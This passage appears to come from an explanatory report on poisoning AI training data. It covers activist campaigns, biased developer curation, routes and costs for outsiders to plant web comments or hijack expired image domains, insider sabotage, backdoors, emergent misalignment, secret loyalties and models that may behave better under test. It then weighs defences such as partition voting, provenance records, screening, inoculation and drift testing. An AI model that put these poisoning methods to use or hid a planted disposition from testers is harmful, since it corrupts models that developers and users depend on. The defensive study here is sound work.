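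The organisers regard this as self-defence. On their website, they cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and call machine intelligence a threat to the human species. One member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that regulation could no longer stop a technology that had already spread around the world. The same person claimed that the members work for major American AI companies.

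When Landymore wrote, Poison Fountain was about a week old, too new to have affected a finished model. It was also unclear how many website owners would join in, or how easily developers could filter out the bad code. If a model later got worse at programming, it would be hard to trace the decline to Poison Fountain, because the web already contained a lot of faulty code.

Fine-tuning on insecure code led Betley and colleagues' model to write that AI should enslave humans, which is close to what Poison Fountain's organisers want to prevent. But that effect needs a fine-tuning set made up mostly of bad code, and hidden links on some websites will not supply anything near that share of a developer's data. If the project has any effect, the most likely one is that models write slightly worse code.

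A Reddit forum with similar aims has had a more visible success. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison, though Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. The forum started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Members posted false claims that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bit him, and that Vance had also died, aged 205. For a while, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary saying that Trump was dead.

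The forum's false claim probably reached DuckDuckGo's search summary through retrieval again, and may not have changed the models themselves. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists models that DuckDuckGo's AI service used, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3. Both came out in 2025, so they cannot have learned about a supposed death in June 2026 from their original training.

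Accounts of its members' motives differ. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, reports that they wanted to draw attention to AI's problems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) says the wider movement aims to make future models less useful. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the forum was "clearly satire". Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, said that companies do much the same thing to promote their brands but don't call it poisoning.

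### Developers with a point of view

A developer controls its whole training set and has to choose the data on some basis. People disagree about whether a choice that suits a government or an ideology counts as corruption, and the Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's models refuse to answer many questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or give the government's view. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but other testers have also found the refusals.

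Some of this happens outside the model, because DeepSeek's app can block an answer. But people who download the model and run it themselves still get many of the refusals, so training must be part of the cause. Training could have this effect without anyone writing propaganda for the training set. A model trained on Chinese websites learns from text that censors have already filtered, and a company that trains its model to refuse illegal requests may simply be obeying the law.

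The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its tests had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although Tibet has no bearing on how to write the program. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to do this, although the pattern looks a little like a backdoor with a political trigger. It suggested that training the model to respond negatively to certain political subjects may have made it do worse work whenever they came up, which would be a form of emergent misalignment. A saboteur would probably also have wanted a trigger that made a bigger difference.

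American developers face the accusation too. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. Musk said this would add missing information and delete errors, while critics said he was trying to make the model share his opinions. It is not publicly known how far xAI carried out the plan. When Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network X a few weeks later, many people blamed its training, but xAI said the cause was a change to the instructions Grok received with each request, which made it echo users' extremist posts. If that is right, the episode was more like Tay's than like data poisoning.

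The experiments on harmless-looking data are a reason to take these cases seriously, whatever the motive. A developer who selects text to make a model loyal to a government may cause side effects that nobody in the government or the company wanted.

### How an outsider's text gets in

Outsiders who want to corrupt training data have to get their material past the people who choose it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, though they did not poison anybody's model. The first used large image collections that were lists of web addresses, from which each user downloaded the pictures. Some of the addresses had expired, and anyone who bought them could replace the pictures. Carlini's team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images. The second used Wikipedia,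 which publishes copies of itself on a fairly predictable schedule. If an attacker made a false edit just before a page was copied, the edit would stay in the copy even if a volunteer corrected the live page minutes later.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the public training collection behind the Olmo 3 models. In July 2026 Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach the training set by multiplying three probabilities:

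P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with their own only in their copies of the pages. Software that extracts the readable text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Dolma 3's rules about matters such as length and repetition then let through 28.8% of the pages, its language filter let through 40.4% of those, and its quality filter let through 47.1% of what was left, for an overall rate of 5.5%. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives an estimate that about 0.13% of pages could carry an inserted comment into the training data.

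That is twice Wikipedia's share, but only if somebody comments on every page that has a comment section. By the same figure, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents into the training set, which is enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, so an anonymous attacker would have to try about 820,000. An attacker who went only to pages with comment sections could skip the other 96.6%.

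The comparison with 250 documents makes the attack look stronger than it was. Those documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens each, and the planted comments only 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. The comments were also fluent questions and answers, while the backdoor needed gibberish. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

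The researchers therefore tested whether such claims would change a model's preferences. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text plus planted praise for one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model found a sentence that favoured the planted choice more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The results for the largest model were:

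| Planted share of pretraining text | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest amount clearly affected the pretrained model, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining two or three percentage points could be chance, since the test used only 20 pairs of sentences for each pair of rivals. These results come from text formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the claims looked more like ordinary comments, the effect on the largest model was about as strong after pretraining but vanished after fine-tuning.

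For this model, the smallest share in the table was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At the estimated survival rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place that many. The attack may be easier in languages with little text on the web, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text.

Graf and colleagues also found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to get text into training data, even though advertisements appear on other people's pages without the owners checking each one. The page that a crawler saves usually doesn't include the advertisement's words. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl.

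These estimates depend on one set of filters, and large AI companies use others that they don't publish. The researchers also posted nothing on live websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators or spam filters would have deleted.

### What each kind of curator controls

An outsider controls a tiny share of the pretraining data and doesn't know which pages a developer will keep. Such limited control may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, which can take only a few hundred documents, but it is very unlikely to cause emergent misalignment, which takes a much larger share of bad data.

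Contractors who write example conversations or rate answers control less text, but it goes into post-training, where a small amount can have a large effect. One contractor could easily deliver the 6,000 examples that Betley and colleagues used to produce broad misalignment. Those examples would make up only 0.3% of two million example conversations, the number Tice and colleagues used in post-training. On present evidence, that is too little to cause broad misalignment, but it is far more than Pallakonda and colleagues needed to teach an agent to steal credentials. The buyer might not notice the harmful examples. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on one online platform had saved time by using a language model for a writing task meant for people.

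An insider at the developer can do things that neither of them can, such as changing the proportions of the mixture, removing examples that would contradict a false rule, or matching the data to the model that will learn from it, as subliminal learning requires. An insider may also know which tests the model has to pass, so developers need records of who changed what. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. That case involved sabotage of the training process rather than a choice of examples, but it shows that someone with access has been willing to interfere. If Poison Fountain's members really work for AI companies, they could do far more damage through their jobs than through hidden links.

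A model's developer chooses the entire training set. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result under a new name has similar power on a smaller scale. They control all the data in the last stage of training, and can try different datasets until the model both behaves as they want and passes the usual tests.

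## Preventing, detecting and undoing the effects of bad training data

An honest developer has several ways to limit the damage from a dishonest data supplier. One comes with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only small amounts of bad data, and using the method with language models takes a lot of computing power.

### Fifty recognisers and a vote

Suppose a developer buys flower photographs from many people and suspects that a few of the photographs are bad, but doesn't know which. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to limit the damage without finding them. The developer divides the photographs into 50 piles, trains a separate recogniser on each pile, and has all 50 recognisers vote on each new flower.

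Each photograph goes into only one pile, so adding a bad one can change at most one vote. If 35 recognisers vote "rose" and 15 vote "daisy", nine bad photographs could at worst turn that into 26 to 24, and "rose" would still win. Ten could produce a tie. In general, k bad photographs cannot change the winner if

(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > 2k

The proof holds even if a single bad photograph gives the attacker complete control of one recogniser. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. The developer counts the votes afresh for each new flower, including one with a blue dot in the corner.

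The developer has to choose each photograph's pile using only the photograph itself. Levine and Feizi do this with, for example, the sum of its pixel values. If the developer dealt the photographs into piles in order, one extra photograph near the front would move all the later ones into different piles and could change every vote. Swapping a good photograph for a bad one counts as two changes, because the old one may leave one pile while the new one joins another. A result of 35 to 15 therefore withstands only four swaps.

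On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the vote with 50 piles was right for 70% of the test photographs. For half of all the test photographs, it was right and would have stayed right after any nine additions to or removals from the training data. On a set of about 39,000 German traffic signs, the vote was right 89% of the time, and the equivalent number of changes was 20.

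The guarantee can never exceed half the number of votes, so more piles allow a stronger one, but they also leave each recogniser with less to learn from. When Levine and Feizi divided CIFAR-10 into 250 piles, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee shrank to five changes. Splitting the 1,000 flower photographs among 50 recognisers would leave each with only 20.

The method works much better if the developer trusts the photographs and doubts only the labels. Each recogniser can then learn from all the photographs without their labels, and use only the labels from its own pile. With 1,000 piles, the answers for half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs withstood 392 false labels, and overall accuracy was 89%.

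There may be no way to improve much on voting when the photographs themselves are suspect. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples and the training set has N, no method can tolerate many more than N/n bad ones. Voting would come within a constant factor of that limit. For 50,000 photographs and a learner that needs 1,000, the limit would be about 50. The conjecture remains unproved.

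Voting fails when the curator supplies most of the data, because methods of this kind depend on bad examples being a small part of the whole, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains. A curator who supplies half of the flower photographs can put about ten bad ones in every pile. If the curator supplies all of them and every daisy is on a lawn, all 50 recognisers can learn to judge by the background and get a daisy in a vase wrong. Their unanimous vote is the strongest possible guarantee that a few photographs could not have changed the answer, but it does not guarantee that the answer is right.

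Earlier guarantees covered average error. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an approximate upper limit on the error that any attacker could cause when a developer discards examples too far from the centre of their class and trains on the rest. The limit holds if the training set is large enough to be representative and discarding outliers does little harm to the clean data.

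The ceiling on average error was 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens, even after an attacker had added bad examples equal to 30% of the clean ones. That result assumed the developer already knew the true centres. When the developer had to calculate them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them, and the error rose to 40%. Film reviews were harder to protect because they contain so many irrelevant words. Adding 3% of bad data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the developer knew the true centres. Levine and Feizi's guarantee applies to each photograph separately, whereas a ceiling on average error doesn't protect any particular one.

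### Five hundred language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the next, so models that vote must agree on each token before any of them can continue. There are also many harmless ways to word an answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. The stricter one is that an attacker cannot change the answer at all, and the more useful one is that an attacker cannot make the models give a particular harmful answer.

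They tested the second on agents that choose the right software tool for a task. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 piles of 100 and used each pile to fine-tune a separate copy of an open model with a billion parameters. A vote among the copies decided which tool the agent used. This was the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to tamper with at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the total, to get the agent to use a different tool.

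Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies at the same time would remove the delay, but the developer would still pay to run 500 models for each answer. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, answers came about six times faster, but the guarantee fell to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

Real attacks may do less damage than the proof allows for. In another test, the researchers tampered with 10% of a set of preferences between answers, which is far too much for a vote among 20 models to guarantee any protection. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the vote.

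The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could make them all vote for the harmful answer. To prevent that, the developer would have to divide the pretraining text as well. Dividing 15 trillion tokens among 500 models would give each one 30 billion, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Developers of large models would not accept 500 models of that size in place of one large one, so they rely on measures that have no such guarantee.

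### Records of where data came from

A developer can start by recording where each example came from, who added it and who has changed it since. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that AI companies should keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. Forethought is mainly worried that an insider, or a foreign power that has hacked the company, could give a model a secret loyalty. Such a model would serve one person's interests and pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Forethought expects secret loyalties to become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

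Complete records of the training data would make it hard to slip in examples that nobody had logged. Investigators could also search them if the finished model behaved strangely. If the records include a fingerprint of each file (a short code calculated from its contents), the developer can notice when someone buys an expired web address and replaces the pictures there.

But a record of an example's source doesn't show whether the example is harmful. If a stranger leaves a comment on a newspaper's website, the record will probably name the newspaper rather than the stranger. Forethought also describes an insider who gets hold of a half-trained model and uses it to design harmless-looking examples that push that model towards a hidden goal. This would work much like subliminal learning. Forethought suggests treating any data created during a training run with extra caution.

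No one has measured how much protection such records give. Forethought, which calls its paper a rough research note, proposes contests in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect the poisoning. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were relying on tests of the finished model, without complete records or reliable protection against someone swapping the tested model for another.

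### Screening the data

The next opportunity is to remove bad examples before training. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested this against an insider who wanted to make Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The training was officially meant to shorten the model's answers. The insider either used subliminal examples that didn't openly mention the favourite, or added questions that invited the model to talk about it and then rewarded praise.

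The researchers tried three ways of screening training data. One used a language model to look for suspicious themes, another looked for words that were much more common than in a trusted dataset, and the third compared the meaning of each example with the trusted data. The third caught 68% of the added questions about turkeys but only 6% of similar questions about the United Kingdom. The screens caught between 2% and 16% of the subliminal examples, while discarding examples at random would have caught 10%. Screening did not noticeably weaken the subliminal attack.

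A stricter screen would catch more bad data, but it would also remove good data. Developers commonly train models on harmful requests to teach them to refuse, and these requests look unusual beside ordinary questions. When the researchers set the word-frequency screen to flag about 10% of clean data, it flagged 78% of a clean set of such requests, so a developer who used that setting would lose most of this safety data.

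Bad training data is hard to detect partly because even experts are poor at predicting what a dataset will teach. The screen in *Alignment Forecasting* asks a language model what would happen if someone trained a model on many answers like the one it is judging. This is a better question than whether the answer looks harmful, but screening in general is not reliable. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

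Filtering works better when a developer wants to keep a whole subject out of a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An article about a hospital's budget may contain one sentence about the right dose of a drug. A document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but theirs labels individual tokens. The developer can then either hide the medical tokens from the model during training or leave them in the text without training the model to predict them.

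Hiding the tokens left their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions and no worse than usual on other subjects. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, although these models are tiny by current standards.

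This method removes knowledge of a subject the developer names in advance. Rathi and Radford did not test it against poisoned data, and it would not obviously help against a trigger nobody has thought of or against 90 harmless facts about a dictator.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern across other research. Filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. Tice and colleagues did reduce harmful choices by removing text about AI, but adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better.

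Casper and colleagues describe a large-scale filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but discarded many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Keeping suspicious examples and diluting them is not a safe alternative, because Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen a poison.

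### Confining a bad trait to a marked context

Inoculation prompting is a way to train on a dataset that has a known fault but is still useful. The developer adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice, to each training example, and leaves the request out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to learn to give dangerous advice only when asked. This fits the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user had asked for insecure code.

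In September 2026, O'Brien, Young and colleagues, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model for bad training data before it saw any. They invented a new token to use as a marker, so that it had no earlier meaning for the model. They then trained a pretrained model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of documents about the marker. In these documents, AI systems misbehave for the sake of safety research when the marker is present, and behave well otherwise.

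After teaching the model to hold a conversation, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of risky advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, each with the marker in its instructions. They repeated this with answers in German, in capital letters, in verse and in Shakespearean English, to see whether a harmless habit would survive. Finally, they tested the model without the marker:

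| | Risky advice | Misaligned behaviour on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same marked examples, no preparation | 49% | 41% |
| Prepared with documents about the marker | 21% | 17% |

The prepared model still used the harmless styles to some extent without the marker, so it had partly separated them from the harmful behaviour. The preparation also helped when the documents described other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, instead of risky advice, so a developer may not need to know exactly what is wrong with the data.

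A model that gives risky advice 21% of the time is still unsafe. The results did not hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Instructions that resembled those in the training examples also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the marker. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, prevented risky advice better and prevented broader misalignment about as well.

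The method also leaves the model with something very like a backdoor, because anyone who can put the marker in its input can set off the harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer can stop the model from writing the marker itself, but that does not protect against instructions that merely resemble the marker.

### Testing the finished model

If bad data gets past these measures, its effects have to be caught by testing the finished model. The usual method is to ask the model questions and have another model score the answers. But the answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a small change in the score may be due to chance.

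Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first tested the same model twice to see how much its score varied when nothing had changed. He then fine-tuned copies on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and tested whether their behaviour changed on a different subject. The test described 30 situations, each worded in six ways, in which a model could accept more resources, access or influence than its task required. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined.

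The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. Llama 3.1 8B has no such setting. The table shows the drop in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy fine-tuned only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training examples | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, reasoning on | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
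| 25% | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| 50% | 15 | 1 | not tested |
| 75% | 30 | 1 | 19 |
| 90% | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 100% | 43 | 12 | 31 |

With reasoning off, the change grew steadily with the share of harmful examples. The five-point change at 25% could be chance, but the other changes are much too large for that. Kaplan's figures suggest that the 25% threshold for bad medical advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* may partly reflect the test's limited ability to detect small changes, although the two studies used different models and questions.

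With reasoning on, the same model looked normal until 90% of its training examples were harmful. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have approved the model trained on 75% harmful examples, and a customer who later switched reasoning off to save money would have seen very different behaviour. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it finished, reduced the change in that model's behaviour from 21 points to 5.

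Kaplan found misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer in less than 2% of cases, so the model doesn't seem to have been planning harm in its reasoning and then hiding it behind an innocent answer. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide part of the change. This may be because the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they mostly affected how the model answers without it.

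Testers with access to the model's parameters can also examine its internal activity. In the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful examples, a pattern associated with seeking power had moved 71% of the way to its final position. But training on correct medical advice had already moved the same pattern about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. Testers can therefore use internal activity to detect that a model has changed, but they need a comparison with harmless training to tell whether the change is bad.

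Rare misbehaviour is much harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Asking the same eight questions hundreds of times doesn't produce enough independent answers, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Combining different tests into one score can also hide a problem. In a trial run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two clearly got worse while the overall score stayed the same.

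This kind of test would miss a backdoor unless one of the questions happened to contain the trigger. A model might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Two other models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The change was no smaller on the questions that looked most like a test than on the others, but that does not rule out the problem.

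### Undoing the damage

If a test reveals a harmful disposition, further training may correct it quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore an emergently misaligned model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, lists mixing in good data and inoculation prompting among the other measures that suppress emergent misalignment on the standard tests. Backdoors can be much harder to remove, and some survive long periods of clean training.

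A repaired model may pass the standard tests and still misbehave in other situations. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in programming tasks and had become misaligned in other ways. Safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Attacks are often limited in a similar way, working best in situations like those in the attacker's data.

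A more dependable remedy, for a developer with good records and saved copies of the model, is to return to a copy from before the bad data and train again without it. This is expensive, and somebody has to work out which data was bad. Anthropic did something similar when it trained Claude Opus 4.8 without the business training that had contributed to dishonesty in the previous model.

### Who has to be honest

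Partition voting protects against a few dishonest suppliers, as long as the person who sorts the data and trains the models is honest. Records are reliable only if whoever keeps them is honest. Screening requires an honest person to choose the screen and, in two of the three methods that Draganov and colleagues tried, a trusted dataset for comparison. An insider who knows how the screen works can keep rewriting examples until they pass, so Forethought suggests that companies limit who knows the details. Inoculation requires a developer who wants to contain the fault and has some idea of what it is.

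Testing the finished model requires the least from the people who supplied the data, because the testers never have to see the data. But Kaplan's method needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model for comparison. The testers must also receive the same model as the public, with the same settings.

If the developer is malicious, it can leave out any safeguard that applies before training ends. Outsiders can still test the finished model. If the developer offers the model only through its own service, outsiders can ask questions and judge the answers, but they can't examine the parameters or be sure that the developer won't later replace the model. The developer can also run the well-known tests in advance and train the model until it passes.

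Outsiders can study a model more closely if anyone can download its parameters. They can switch off its reasoning, examine its internal activity and retrain it on their own data. But they still won't know what data it was trained on unless the developer publishes it, and they may never guess the trigger of a backdoor. If they do find a problem, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, as Casper and colleagues point out.

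Users of such a model can also restrict what it can do. Forethought includes controls of this kind among the defences worth studying, because they can prevent harm even if nobody has detected the poison. An agent with the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted can send an attacker only the login credentials it can reach. A company that doubts a model's developer can keep credentials away from the agent, block its connections to unknown addresses and have a person approve payments. These restrictions make the agent less useful, since much of its value comes from acting without such checks.
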